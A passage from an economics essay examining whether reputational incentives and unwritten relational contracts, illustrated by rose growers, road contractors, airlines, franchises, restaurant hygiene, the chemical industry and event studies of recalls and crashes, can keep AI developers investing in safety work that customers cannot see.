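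Still, frequent failures can reveal a careless developer fairly quickly. Suppose customers initially think it equally likely that a developer always invests or always skimps. With the probabilities of the noisy case, ten years without an incident would make them about 95 percent sure that it invests. Now suppose the only possible incident is a catastrophe, with a yearly probability of 0.1 percent if the developer invests and 1 percent if it skimps. Ten years without one would raise their confidence only from 50 to 52 percent.

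The incentive also shrinks. Suppose V is still $2,069 million, and skipping the work that guards only against catastrophe raises the yearly probability of one from 0.1 to 1 percent. The expected loss of future rent from skipping it is 0.9 × 0.009 × $2,069 million, or about $17 million. The developer would spend no more than that on this work to protect its reputation, however many people a catastrophe would hurt.

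Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model has the same weakness. Suppose the interest rate is 11 percent, quality becomes obsolete once a year on average, and bad products break down three times a decade while good ones never do. In the model, a trusted firm can then keep investing if this costs up to about 66 percent of what a good product is worth. If a bad product breaks down only once a century, the limit falls to about 7.5 percent. In both cases, investment would be worthwhile at a cost of up to about 90 percent of a good product's worth.

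A large enough catastrophe might also leave no later period in which to punish anyone. If it destroyed the developer or its market, the developer would lose its future rent whatever customers decided, so their threat to leave would give it no extra reason to invest in safety. The people running the company may fear a catastrophe for their own sake, or because they care about others, but those motives don't come from reputation.

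Small failures could show customers how much a developer invests in safety if small and large failures came from the same neglect. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, tested a similar idea by putting 10,000 factual questions to 21 openly downloadable language models and grading the severity of their errors, from slight imprecision to confident invention. Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard ones. The predicted ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.44 with the actual one, where 1 would be a perfect match. The method predicted too few severe errors for 17 of the 21 models and too many for none. Two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, got the same share of questions wrong but differed clearly in how their errors were spread between mild and severe. This evidence is indirect, because even severe factual errors are far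 from catastrophes, but it suggests that customers who extrapolate from minor failures may be too optimistic about large ones.

Developers can forecast some rare failures better than that. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each test question was to draw out a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of questions grew. From 900 questions, the method could forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. But it assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the questions in actual use, and it extrapolates to rarer cases of a behavior the developer already knows to look for. The developer also runs it internally, so customers get a signal only if the developer publishes the results.

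*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists among its open research questions which small failures, if any, foreshadow a loss of control over an AI system. If the same work, such as thorough testing, reduces both embarrassing errors and catastrophic ones, customers who punish the errors also protect themselves against catastrophe. If a developer can separate the two, it has reason to spend where customers will notice. Suppose $100 million of the $400 million in our example prevents the frequent incidents and $300 million guards only against catastrophe. The developer would keep spending the $100 million, because skipping it puts $466 million of future rent at risk. It would drop the other $300 million, and its customers could go on trusting it for decades.

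## What do suppliers and employees show about unwritten promises?

The theory is hard to test on real businesses because no firm's accounts record what its future dealings with a partner are worth. Kenyan rose growers are an unusually good case because a public auction shows every week how much they could gain by breaking a promise.

### Roses on Valentine's Day

Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, studied Kenyan growers who sell roses directly to foreign buyers, typically wholesalers. Courts are little help in this trade because roses spoil quickly. A buyer can refuse to pay and claim that the roses arrived in bad condition, and the grower can claim otherwise. Of 74 producers in their survey, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts had any provision on the volume, quality and schedule of deliveries.

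The growers can also sell at the Dutch flower auctions, where prices peak around Valentine's Day, while direct buyers mostly pay the same price all year. Microeconomic Insights' *The value of international business relationships*, a summary of the research, gives the example of a grower who sells roses to a florist for $10,000 when they would fetch $25,000 at auction. If the grower delivers anyway, the relationship must be worth at least $15,000 to the grower. The florist could take the roses and refuse to pay, so if it pays, the relationship must be worth at least $10,000 to the florist. The relationship is therefore worth at least $25,000 to the two together, which is the auction value of the roses. The price the florist pays cancels out, as the bonus did in MacLeod and Malcomson's condition, and the researchers didn't need to know anyone's costs or expectations.

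They used customs records on 189 established relationships between 56 exporters and 71 buyers. For each relationship, they found the week of the season when the roses would have been worth most at auction, which was Valentine's week in about 40 percent of cases. By this measure, the average relationship was worth at least 3.84 times its average weekly revenue. This is a minimum because it is based on the largest temptation the two sides resisted, and they might have resisted a larger one.

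The next test was whether growers already faced as much temptation to break their promises as they could be trusted with. If so, when the auction price was 1 percent higher than expected, the buyer and the grower would have to trade 1 percent fewer roses. The estimated drop was 0.94 percent. That estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.2 to 1.7 percent, but it suggests that the parties traded only as much as they could trust each other with. Relationships didn't end more often in weeks when auction prices were high.

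In the original version of our example, the developer has almost seven times as much to lose as to gain from breaking its promise. The evidence from roses suggests that such a wide margin may not last. Customers who trust a developer may rely on it for more and more, until it has as much to gain from breaking its promise as it has to lose.

Relationships also became more valuable with age. Macchiavello and Morjaria followed the same relationships over three seasons and found that doubling the number of past shipments went with a value about 50 percent higher. Following the same relationships matters because weak ones tend to end early, which would make old relationships look valuable even if none had grown. In the simplest theory, value wouldn't rise with age, because the parties can use the same plan every year.

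Their explanation is that buyers gradually learn which growers are reliable. Suppose a buyer starts with a belief θ₀ that a grower is reliable, and an unreliable grower fails to deliver with probability λ each time. After τ successful deliveries in a row, the buyer's belief is

θ = θ₀/(θ₀ + (1 − θ₀)(1 − λ)^τ).

If θ₀ is 50 percent and λ is 10 percent, the belief rises to 74 percent after ten deliveries and to 99.5 percent after 50. The buyer then learns almost nothing from further deliveries. But a relationship could also become more valuable because the two sides get better at working together, so the researchers needed another test.

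### Which promises the growers kept

After a disputed presidential election at the end of December 2007, ethnic violence broke out in some of Kenya's rose-growing regions but not in others. Growers in the affected regions reported that, on average, half their workers were missing a few weeks before Valentine's Day. None of the 74 producers had anticipated it. They couldn't supply everyone, so they had to choose which promises to keep.

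Growers in the conflict regions cut their auction sales first. These fell by about half, while deliveries to direct buyers fell by only about 16 percent, even though most direct buyers were paying less than the auction price. Some growers also tried to keep their workers, for example by setting up camps for those under threat. Growers who sold only at the auctions lost a larger share of their workers than growers who sold only to direct buyers. The gap was about 40 percentage points after adjusting for location, workforce and type of firm, though this comparison covers only 42 growers.

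Among their direct buyers, growers favored those between the newest and the oldest. Deliveries during the violence, relative to normal deliveries to the same buyer, rose with the number of past shipments up to about 500 and then fell. About a quarter of the relationships in the conflict regions were past that point. This rise and fall did not appear in the peaceful regions.

This pattern can be explained if buyers learn over time how reliable a grower is. A new relationship isn't yet worth much, so the grower has little reason to protect it. A buyer that has had years of good deliveries will blame the violence for a missed shipment and won't think worse of the grower. The buyers in between are already valuable but not yet convinced, so a grower most needs to impress them. If growers had only been getting better at working with their buyers, their neglect of their oldest customers would be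 hard to explain.

The study covers only one industry and a single week of crisis, and the customs records don't show the variety of rose. A similar pattern could appear if growers sent their longest-standing buyers varieties that were harder to harvest without workers. The researchers found no sign of this in the weight of the roses, the only characteristic they could check.

The inverted U suggests that a long good record may not keep an AI developer careful. The previous section showed that, in theory, one incident does little damage to a nearly perfect reputation, and the growers behaved as if they knew this. An AI developer that customers have trusted for years may likewise expect them to forgive a rushed release, especially if the developer has a good excuse.

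### Does a shared history help without a future?

Partners with a long history may do better because they have learned to work together, or because they expect more business and therefore keep their promises. *The Role of Repeated Interactions* (Gil and Marion, 2009) separated these explanations using 5,120 auctions in which California's transportation department awarded road contracts between 1996 and 2005.

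Contractors bidding for a project must name their main subcontractors. Once work is under way, replacing a subcontractor is expensive, so the subcontractor can work slowly or demand more money. A contractor that trusts its subcontractors expects less of this and can afford to bid less.

Gil and Marion counted how often each contractor had worked with the subcontractors on its list, and how many state road projects would come up in the same district over the following year. The number of projects depends on what roads the state needs, not on how well a contractor and subcontractor get along. Counting the pair's own future projects would have confused cause and effect, because a pair that works well together will bid low now and also get more work later.

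Their estimates imply that a contractor with nine past dealings with its subcontractors bid about 2.5 percent less than one with none, or nearly $80,000 less on an average project of about $3.1 million. But this benefit depended on upcoming work. It was statistically indistinguishable from zero where no projects were coming up, and projects one to two years away made no difference to it. The published version, *Self-Enforcing Agreements and Relational Contracting* (2013), reports the same pattern where little future work was expected.

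These results are about prices. The data don't show how hard any subcontractor worked, and they leave out road contracts from local governments, which were a large part of the market. The finding on distant projects may not show impatience, because firms may not have known about work two years away.

Still, the study gives an AI developer's customer a reason not to rely on ten years of careful testing alone, especially if the developer expects to lose the account soon or leave that line of business.

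### Airlines in the 2008 crisis

A shock can also reduce the value of future dealings for a whole industry at once. Gil, Kim and Zanarone (2018) studied this in *The Value of Relational Contracts in Outsourcing*, using US major airlines, which pay independent regional airlines to fly some of their routes.

The unwritten promise concerns bad weather. When a storm reduces how many planes an airport can handle, the authorities ration landing slots. The major airline may then want a regional partner to give up a slot so that a more profitable flight can land on time. This costs the regional airline money and worsens its punctuality record, and the exchange system involves no payment. Instead, the major airlines informally count flights cancelled at their request toward the minimum that the regional airline must fly to earn its fee.

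This cooperation stayed mostly within partnerships, according to records from New York's three main airports on one day in February 2016. Of the 195 slots American Airlines supplied, 84 went to its own flights, 15 to regional airlines it owned, 80 to independent partners, and only 16 to airlines outside its network. Most of the slots that independent regional airlines gave up likewise went to their major partner or its other regional airlines.

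Gil and colleagues estimated what each partnership was worth using much the same logic as the rose study. A regional airline is most tempted to refuse to cooperate when storms hit all of its routes at once. If it would cooperate even then, the partnership must be worth at least what the airline gives up by cooperating. They therefore used the usual snow and rain across the routes a regional airline flew for a given major airline as a rough measure of the partnership's value before the crisis.

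They then checked whether the regional airline flying a route for a major in the fall of 2006 was still flying it for that major in the fall of 2010. It was in about 59 percent of the 6,516 cases. Routes in snowier networks were more likely to survive, by 15 percentage points for a typical difference in snow (one standard deviation). Routes in rainier networks were also more likely to survive, by 14 points for a typical difference in rain. The pattern held when the researchers compared different partners on the same route, so it doesn't just reflect which routes the crisis hit hardest. They found no consistent link between weather and survival for the period from 2003 to 2006, when there was no comparable shock.

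The weakest part of the argument is the inference from weather to the value of a partnership. It assumes that the partnerships had already promised about as much as they could support. If they hadn't, bad weather might only make a network more expensive to run. The result for the number of freezing months was also the opposite of the results for snow and rain. Gil and colleagues say this is because freezing months tend to have clearer skies.

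The later published version of this research, *Relationships Under Stress* (2021), emphasizes that the major airlines kept their unwritten agreements after the crisis but reduced their scope until the remaining promises were credible again. They were more likely to drop routes where the partnership had been worth less. An AI developer whose prospects worsened might similarly keep testing for some dangers and stop testing for others. Its customers might not know which tests it had dropped, whereas an airline knows which routes it has dropped.

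The movie industry provides similar evidence. Gil and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Barron and colleagues, which found that a theater company was more likely to keep a risky film on screen if its relationship with the distributor was more valuable. A study of Rwandan coffee mills, discussed in a later section, shows that competition can weaken such relationships.

### Workers who could shirk

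Employers face the same problem when they can't prove in court how hard someone worked. One solution is to pay more than the going wage and dismiss anyone caught shirking. As Fahn and colleagues explain, the employer then has no reason to lie about a worker's performance, because it would have to hire an equally skilled replacement at the same high wage. But workers make an effort because they expect high wages later, not because of wages already paid, so they have to trust the employer too.

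In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) set up a laboratory labor market to see whether such arrangements would form by themselves. Participants played firms and workers and traded over a series of rounds, with more workers than jobs. A firm could make an offer publicly to all workers or privately to one.

In one version of the market, the experimenters enforced the agreed effort. In a second, workers took the wage and then chose their effort, and firms could recognize workers they had hired before. A third version also let workers choose their effort but reshuffled everyone's identity each round, so nobody could build a relationship.

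In an experiment by Brown and colleagues, most trades started with a private offer when nobody enforced effort but firms could recognize their workers. Firms punished low effort by ending the relationship. The pairs that lasted had high effort from the start and shared the gains generously, and the market came to look like a set of separate two-person partnerships. When the experimenters enforced effort, most trades started with a public offer and most pairs traded only once, because neither side cared whom it dealt with.

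Effort was much lower when participants couldn't recognize each other. It also fell in the final round of the market where relationships could form, as the theory predicts.

Because the experimenters chose the rules, the differences between the markets are good evidence that the chance to build a relationship caused the higher effort. But the stakes were small, and each firm learned exactly how much effort its worker had made, while customers of an AI developer seldom have such good information.

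The threat of unemployment might partly explain the workers' effort, since a worker who lost a job might not find another. A follow-up, *Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2005), created a market with more jobs than workers. A worker could shirk and then move to a firm that knew nothing about it. Many still worked hard, because firms paid good workers more than the going wage and a worker who left would lose that extra pay.

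This is encouraging for AI developers' customers, who are often easy to replace. A developer still loses income if a customer leaves and the replacement pays less.

Wages outside the laboratory offer more indirect evidence. Fahn and colleagues discuss a 1988 model by Thomas and Worrall in which a firm keeps pay fairly steady in bad times, when it is tempted to cut wages, and its workers stay in good times, when they are tempted to leave for higher pay. The model predicts that firms postpone some pay in good times and bring some forward in bad times. Fahn and colleagues note that this is consistent with evidence that Balke and Lamadon published in 2022.

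### What General Motors found hard to copy

A promise can also fail even when both sides have plenty of future business to protect. In a 2014 article on the decline of General Motors, Susan Helper and Rebecca Henderson argued that the company lost ground to rivals such as Toyota partly because it struggled to build relational contracts with its suppliers and factory workers, whom it had long treated as interchangeable. Gil and colleagues cite the article to support the broader claim that relational contracts help explain why some firms keep outperforming others with similar technology.

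Workers on Toyota's assembly lines pull a cord when they notice a problem, which can stop the whole line. A rival can install the same cord in an afternoon, but it will only work as intended if workers believe that nobody will punish them for stopping production and know which problems are serious enough. Gibbons and Henderson call the first condition credibility and the second clarity.

Credibility is especially hard to build for a company whose past conduct contradicts its promise. A supplier that has repeatedly lost orders to the lowest bidder will doubt a sudden offer of partnership, and may need years of good treatment before it believes the offer. Clarity takes time too, because the two sides have to work through many cases before they agree on what the promise covers.

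The history of one company can't show how much any of this contributed to General Motors' decline. The company also had heavy pension and health care costs, for example, although Helper and Henderson considered those costs a seriously incomplete explanation.

An AI developer can give its safety testers a power like pulling the cord by letting them delay a release. The testers would need to know what kind of finding justifies a delay and believe that delaying a release wouldn't harm their careers. A written policy can help explain what justifies a delay, but whether testers believe their careers are safe depends more on what happened to the last person who delayed a release. A later section looks at whether employees can hold their own company to its safety promises.

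### What carries over to hidden safety work

In most of these cases, the partner soon finds out whether the other side kept its promise, and suffers if it didn't. Neither is guaranteed when an AI developer promises safety work that outsiders can't see.

| Setting | What the partner sees | When | Who suffers if the promise is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan roses | Whether the roses arrived in good condition | On delivery | The buyer |
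| California roads | Whether the subcontractor did its part | During the project | Mainly the contractor |
| Airline slots | Whether the regional airline gave up its slot | The same day | The major airline and its passengers |
| Laboratory market | The worker's exact effort | The same round | The firm |
| Hidden safety work | A report, an incident or nothing | Possibly years later, or never | Customers, and people who never dealt with the developer |

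The delay matters because a developer can skimp every year until its customers find out. Take the original example, in which skimping saves $400 million a year, the rent is $300 million a year and δ is 0.9, and change only the number of years, T, that customers need to find out. The developer saves c in each of those years and loses its rent afterwards, so it keeps its promise if

c(1 + δ + … + δᵀ⁻¹) ≤ δᵀR/(1 − δ).

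With T = 1, this is the condition from the second section. If customers take five years to find out that the developer has skimped, it would save about $1,638 million and lose about $1,771 million by skimping, both in present value, so the promise still holds. If they take six years, it would save $1,874 million and lose only $1,594 million, so it would skimp. This assumes that customers always find out eventually. If they might not, the promise is weaker still.

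A developer's incentive to invest in safety also depends on who would be harmed. A florist pays for a reliable supplier because a missed delivery would leave it with no roses to sell on Valentine's Day. If an insurer's AI model also endangers people who have no dealings with the insurer, the insurer has less reason to pay for their protection than for its own. Suppose customers pay only for the part of safety that protects them, and the rent falls from $300 million to $40 million a year. Even if customers found out within a year, the developer would save $400 million by skimping and lose only $360 million.

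These differences also make it harder to measure how much a developer's reputation is worth. Macchiavello and Morjaria could infer the value of a relationship because they could see growers keep delivering when auction prices were high. An AI developer's customers may also keep buying when the developer is tempted to skimp on safety, but that doesn't show that it kept its promise, because it may have skimped without anyone noticing.

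## What happens when many firms share one name?

Most of the firms in the previous section traded under their own names, so a firm that broke its promises damaged mainly its own reputation. But a McDonald's restaurant shares its name with thousands of others, and a customer who gets food poisoning at one may avoid them all. Many of these restaurants are franchises, which means that the company that owns the brand (the franchisor) lets an independent owner (the franchisee) run an outlet under it in exchange for fees.

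A franchisee that spends less on cleaning keeps all the savings, but some of the customers it drives away would have gone to other outlets. Lafontaine and Raynaud (2002) explain in *The Role of Residual Claims and Self-Enforcement in Franchise Contracting* that a franchisee's most profitable level of quality is therefore always lower than the level the franchisor wants.

Suppose our AI developer is one of ten equal developers that customers can't tell apart. Each earns a rent of $300 million a year, and when one skimps on safety, customers cut the premium they pay all ten by a tenth. The developer that skimps loses $30 million a year, which is worth $270 million today at δ = 0.9. It skimps because that loss is less than the $400 million it saves. The other nine together lose $2,430 million in present value. Each developer would bear enough of the damage to keep its promise only if there were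 at most six of them.

### How franchisors protect a brand

A franchisor could run every outlet itself, but a manager on a fixed salary gains little from working harder. In Lafontaine and Raynaud's simplest model, an outlet's sales are ae plus luck, where e is the effort of whoever runs it and a is how much each unit of effort adds to sales. Effort costs e²/2. An owner who keeps all the proceeds chooses e = a, which is the efficient amount. An owner who pays the franchisor a fraction α of sales chooses e = (1 − α)a. Royalties and advertising fees usually take 6 to 10 percent of revenue. At those rates, the model predicts that the owner puts in at least 90 percent of the efficient effort.

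But an owner who keeps the outlet's profit also has a reason to raise it at the chain's expense. Lafontaine and Raynaud argue that this is why franchisors also rely on the threat of termination. Franchisees earn more than they could elsewhere, and they would lose that extra income if the franchisor caught them cutting corners and ended the contract. Keeping the profit motivates daily work that is hard to watch but shows up in the outlet's sales, while the threat of termination covers duties that are easy to check but do little for those sales, such as using approved suppliers.

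The threat of termination weakens near the end of a contract, when little rent remains. Franchisors can deal with this by offering good franchisees a renewal or another outlet. They also write detailed manuals, some with photographs of how each dish should look, which make a breach easier to prove. They run some outlets themselves, about 20 percent on average in the United States. Lafontaine and Raynaud cite a 1991 study by Brickley and colleagues, which found that company-run outlets were more common in states that restricted termination. That makes sense if franchisors rely on the threat and run more outlets themselves where the law weakens it.

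Kaufmann and Lafontaine (1994), in *Costs of Control*, used financial data to estimate how much economic rent McDonald's left to its franchisees. After subtracting the cost of buying in, they put its present value at about $300,000 to $455,000 in 1982 dollars. A franchisee already in business had more than that to lose, because it had already paid the entry fee and could not recover it.

McDonald's could apparently have charged more for entry. Kaufmann and Lafontaine argue that it didn't because it wanted owners who depended on their restaurants for a living, and such people couldn't afford to pay the full value up front. Another reason, described in the US Tax Court case *Canterbury v. Commissioner*, is that Ray Kroc, who built the company, believed a franchisor that made a large profit before a restaurant opened had little incentive to oversee it afterwards. The initial fee stayed at $12,500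 from 1960 to 1987, while a restaurant's average yearly sales rose from about $249,000 to $1.35 million.

Rents may also make up for weak inspection. *An Empirical Analysis of Self-Enforcement Mechanisms*, a study of 5,547 new franchised hotels, found that hotels far from the franchisor's headquarters were larger, more often in a high quality tier, and earned more revenue. This fits the idea that franchisors leave more rent to outlets that are harder to check on, although revenue is only a rough guide to rent.

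### Clean kitchens in Los Angeles

Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, tested whether a shared name makes restaurants cleaner and whether franchisees take advantage of that name. They used data from 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants in Los Angeles County between 1995 and 1998. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100 but couldn't fine anyone. Customers rarely saw the results until 1998, when the county began issuing letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows (discussed in a later section).

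The grades made it possible to test the effect of reputation. Before 1998, customers could judge a chain restaurant's hygiene partly by their experience at its other outlets, which they couldn't do for an independent restaurant. Once every restaurant had a grade, customers could learn little more about hygiene from a chain's name, so any difference in hygiene between chains and independents that came from reputation should have shrunk.

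Before the grades were introduced, chain restaurants scored about 3.7 points higher than similar independents in the same area. For comparison, inspectors deducted three points for evidence of cockroaches. Chains with a larger share of their US outlets in Los Angeles scored even higher, perhaps because the chains could monitor those outlets more easily. After the grades were introduced, independents improved by about 3.9 points more than chains did.

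Franchised outlets scored about 0.6 points lower than company-owned ones before grading began, and improved by about 1.1 points more afterwards. At Burger King, the gap fell from 4.89 points to 0.1. Customers couldn't tell the two kinds of outlet apart, so franchisees seem to have relied on a reputation that others paid to maintain.

The evidence on franchisees is weaker than the evidence on chains. The gap between franchised and company-owned restaurants was not statistically significant in the most demanding comparison. Average hygiene scores also rose, from 78.9 to 83.2, at 20 restaurants that passed from company to franchisee ownership before grading began. Jin and Leslie suggest that any new owner may make improvements at first.

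Sharing a name therefore didn't ruin hygiene. Customers could learn about a chain from more outlets, and headquarters had a reason to inspect them. But reputation alone left about three-quarters of all restaurants short of an A before grading began.

### How a bad past traps newcomers

An industry can share a reputation even if nobody owns its name. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models how such a reputation forms and why it can stay bad after the people who ruined it have left.

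In the 1993 working-paper version, some members of a group are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who cheat if it pays. Each member deals with a new customer every period. A customer who trusts the member offers a valuable job, worth B to the member, and a customer who doesn't offers a lesser one, worth b. Cheating brings an extra gain G. Customers learn of a member's past cheating only with probability x, so they also judge members by the group's record. In the simplest case, opportunists stay honest if

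G < δx(B − b),

where δ also allows for the chance that the member leaves the group. The right side is the trust a cheat can expect to lose in the next period. The condition assumes that customers trust anyone with a clean record, which makes sense only if most people with clean records are honest.

Suppose that cheating becomes so profitable for one period that every opportunist cheats, and then conditions return to normal. The opportunists keep cheating, because they have already cheated and, in this version, cheating more doesn't make discovery more likely. Customers don't always find out, so many opportunists still appear honest.

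A newcomer who has never cheated looks just like an undiscovered cheat, so customers trust neither. The newcomer could stay honest until enough of the old cheats have left, but that means giving up G every period for no reward. If the wait is too long, the newcomer cheats too, and so does the next one, so the number of cheats never falls far enough for trust to return. A brief crackdown may not help, because customers stay suspicious after it ends.

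The developer in our example faces a similar choice if it enters a distrusted industry. Suppose customers pay it no premium for its first few years, however careful it is, and $300 million a year after that if it has never skimped. While it waits, it gives up the $400 million a year it could save by skimping on safety. This is the same calculation as for slow detection in the previous section, so the developer would put up with five years of undeserved distrust but not six.

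The trap depends on customers not knowing how long a member has been around. Business customers can look up when an AI developer was founded, so a careful newcomer might escape the industry's past reputation more easily than newcomers in Tirole's model do. Escaping it would be harder with members of the public who think of all AI companies as one group.

Tirole also considers a firm that can dismiss workers it catches doing poor work. The threat of dismissal helps the firm keep a good reputation, because customers pay it well and its workers want to stay. If the firm already has a bad reputation, its jobs may be worth so little that the threat doesn't deter poor work.

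### The chemical industry's codes

The American chemical industry tried to repair a shared reputation without expelling anyone. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) report that the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. During that decade, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished individual companies from the industry as a whole.

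In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership. The codes required members to work on reducing pollution, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of the study it had never done so.

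King and Lenox measured toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly, relative to their peers, than non-members did.

That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. This second test relied only on companies that joined or left during the period, so it couldn't easily detect an effect. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and the program might have helped in ways that emissions don't measure. Still, King and Lenox found no sign that the program made its members improve faster. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry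 responded that it had since replaced the codes and added a mandatory security program with outside verification.

King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear power industry, whose association inspected plants and had the backing of a government regulator. Twice the association gave its own assessment to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They also point out that companies joined Responsible Care to protect their reputation, and that a trade association can protect it by changing public opinion without reducing pollution. AI developers that publish a common set of safety principles could likewise protect their reputation without improving safety, especially if outsiders can't check the work behind the principles.

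### AI models inside other companies' products

When a business builds a product such as a customer chatbot on another company's AI model, the two companies share some of the blame if the product fails. The business decides how thoroughly to test the chatbot and when a person should check its answers. If it is careless about either, people may also lose trust in the model's developer. This is close to the franchise problem, and the developer can respond much as a franchisor does, by setting rules for how businesses use the model, checking whether they follow them, and cutting off those that don't.

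But being cut off may cost such a business very little. A franchisee that loses its McDonald's contract can't open a McDonald's elsewhere, but a business that can move its chatbot to a rival's model in a week loses perhaps a week's profit. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, it can't take back the copies.

The damage can also go the other way, because a developer that skimps on testing puts every business that uses its model at risk. A later section describes a formal model of how these companies share responsibility for safety.

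### Rivals that nobody can expel

Competing developers may also share a reputation. In *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers* (2026), the blogger Rod Trent argues that people treat AI as a single category, so one company's failure makes them distrust the others. He reports that only about 15 percent of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, and that 46 percent of software developers distrust the accuracy of AI tools. Trent doesn't name the surveys, and low trust overall doesn't show that distrust spreads from one company to another. A better test would be to survey the same people about one company before and after a failure at another.

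One developer's accident could do only limited damage to other developers' reputations, because customers who leave that developer may go to another. Large business customers know whose model they are buying and can punish that developer alone. But voters and legislators may be more likely to react against the whole industry.

If developers share a reputation, it helps that there are few of them at the frontier. With three equal developers in our example, each would bear $900 million of the damage from its own skimping, more than twice what it would save. But a small developer that would bear little of the damage could still ruin the others' reputation.

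McDonald's can end a careless franchisee's contract and take away its name, but no AI developer can expel a rival from the industry. A trade association could expel the rival from its membership, but the rival would keep selling its models, and the public would still see it as an AI company. King and Lenox add that antitrust law often limits the penalties competitors can impose on each other.

Developers could create a name that fewer firms share and that those firms control. Lafontaine and Raynaud describe France's "label rouge" system, in which groups of food producers jointly own a quality label. The group inspects its members and can expel them, and shoppers pay more for food with the label. If customers paid our developer's $300 million premium only for AI models with such a label, a developer expelled for skimping on safety would again lose $2,700 million. The label would not restrain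 developers that never joined, and an accident at one of them could still turn the public against the rest.

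## Who would punish an AI developer for neglecting safety?

No AI developer can expel a careless rival from the industry, so any punishment has to come from the customers, employees, investors and governments who deal with that company. Economists have measured what companies in other industries lose after recalls, crashes and scandals, which gives some idea of how severe the punishment might be.

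Researchers mostly use event studies to estimate how much a company loses when its reputation suffers. When bad news about a listed company comes out, they compare the change in its share price over the next few days with the change they would have expected given how the whole market moved. The gap is an estimate of the future profit that investors think the company has lost. Researchers then subtract direct costs, such as repairs and fines, and usually attribute the rest to reputation. For our developer, that remainder would be the future rent it loses when customers stop trusting it.

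### Recalls, crashes and pollution

In a 1985 study of drug and car recalls, Jarrell and Peltzman estimated that a company's value fell by 12 times the direct costs of the recall, according to Jovanovic's *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (2020). Jovanovic also cites a figure from Karpoff that implies a multiple of only about four. The evidence for cars is patchier. In *Preventing Corporate Crises*, Marcus, Bromiley and Goodman found that shareholders' losses from car recalls were mostly confined to a few days around the news, and to one company, Chrysler, in two periods of the 1970s.

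A loss of 12 times the direct costs sounds like a strong deterrent, but Jovanovic's model suggests it can still be too weak. Buyers in the model can't see how much effort a firm puts into quality, and a recall is the only public sign that the effort was low. The firm must compensate its customers in full for the defect. Its price also drops after a recall and then slowly recovers. If the cost of effort is half its square, the firm chooses

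effort = (value today − value just after a recall) + direct cost of a recall.

Just after a recall, the term in brackets is zero, so only the direct cost keeps the firm careful. Its effort rises as its reputation recovers, because it again has a reputation to lose. Jovanovic fitted the model to makers of transportation equipment between 1978 and 2007 and estimated that reputation made up about 8.3 percent of a firm's value. He also estimated that the market produced only 26 percent of the welfare possible if contracts could specify quality. Fixing this would require taxing each recall at about 60 percent of an average firm's value and subsidizing production. These numbers depend heavily on the model.

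Plane crashes allow a finer test, since only some are the airline's fault. Mitchell and Maloney (1989) compared 34 crashes due to pilot error with 22 in which the airline was not at fault. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reports that airlines' shares fell by about 2.3 percent, or roughly $31 million in 1990 dollars, in the two days after a pilot-error crash. Airlines carry a lot of insurance, so the direct costs of the crash account for little of this loss. Higher insurance premiums in later years explain a third to a half of the loss, and lost trust among passengers may explain the rest.

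An early version of the study found no reaction to crashes that weren't the airline's fault. Cato Institute's *The Flight from Equity* (1988) concluded that travelers can tell which airlines are less safe and will take their business elsewhere, but Rose was more cautious. In the study's published version, shares also fell after no-fault crashes, by about half as much as after crashes that were the airline's fault, but the estimate was too imprecise for a statistical test to distinguish the two groups.

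Rose also explains why a small penalty is hard to interpret. Passengers don't expect any airline to be perfectly safe, so a single crash may not change their opinion of the airline. A small penalty could mean that reputation hardly matters, or that airlines fear for their reputations so much that they never skimp on safety. In the second case, the crashes that still happen are bad luck, and passengers have no reason to punish anyone.

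The results are clearer for pollution. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but that the losses were similar in size to the legal penalties. A summary of the research by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, says the sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share values fell by an average of 1.69 percent when the press first reported an allegation. In cases with known penalties, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average bill for cleaning up or complying was $93.6 million. When the researchers left out cases that first became public at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss in share value, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero.

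In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis with the original data and then with more recent cases. They again found no significant reputational penalty on average. They also found that legal penalties had shrunk relative to the companies' market value.

| Event | Who suffers most | Loss beyond direct costs |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and car recalls | Customers | Large: the total loss is about 4 to 12 times the direct costs |
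| Pilot-error crashes | Passengers and crew | Modest: part of a 2.3 percent fall in share value |
| Fraud | Parties the firm trades with | Over 90 percent of the total penalty |
| Environmental violations | Mostly outsiders | Not distinguishable from zero |

The fraud figure comes from earlier work by Karpoff and Lott, which Mirova also summarizes. The comparison with pollution is more convincing because the same researchers studied both. Still, the events in the table differ in many ways besides who suffers, and the airline evidence fits the pattern only loosely.

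### When the victims are strangers

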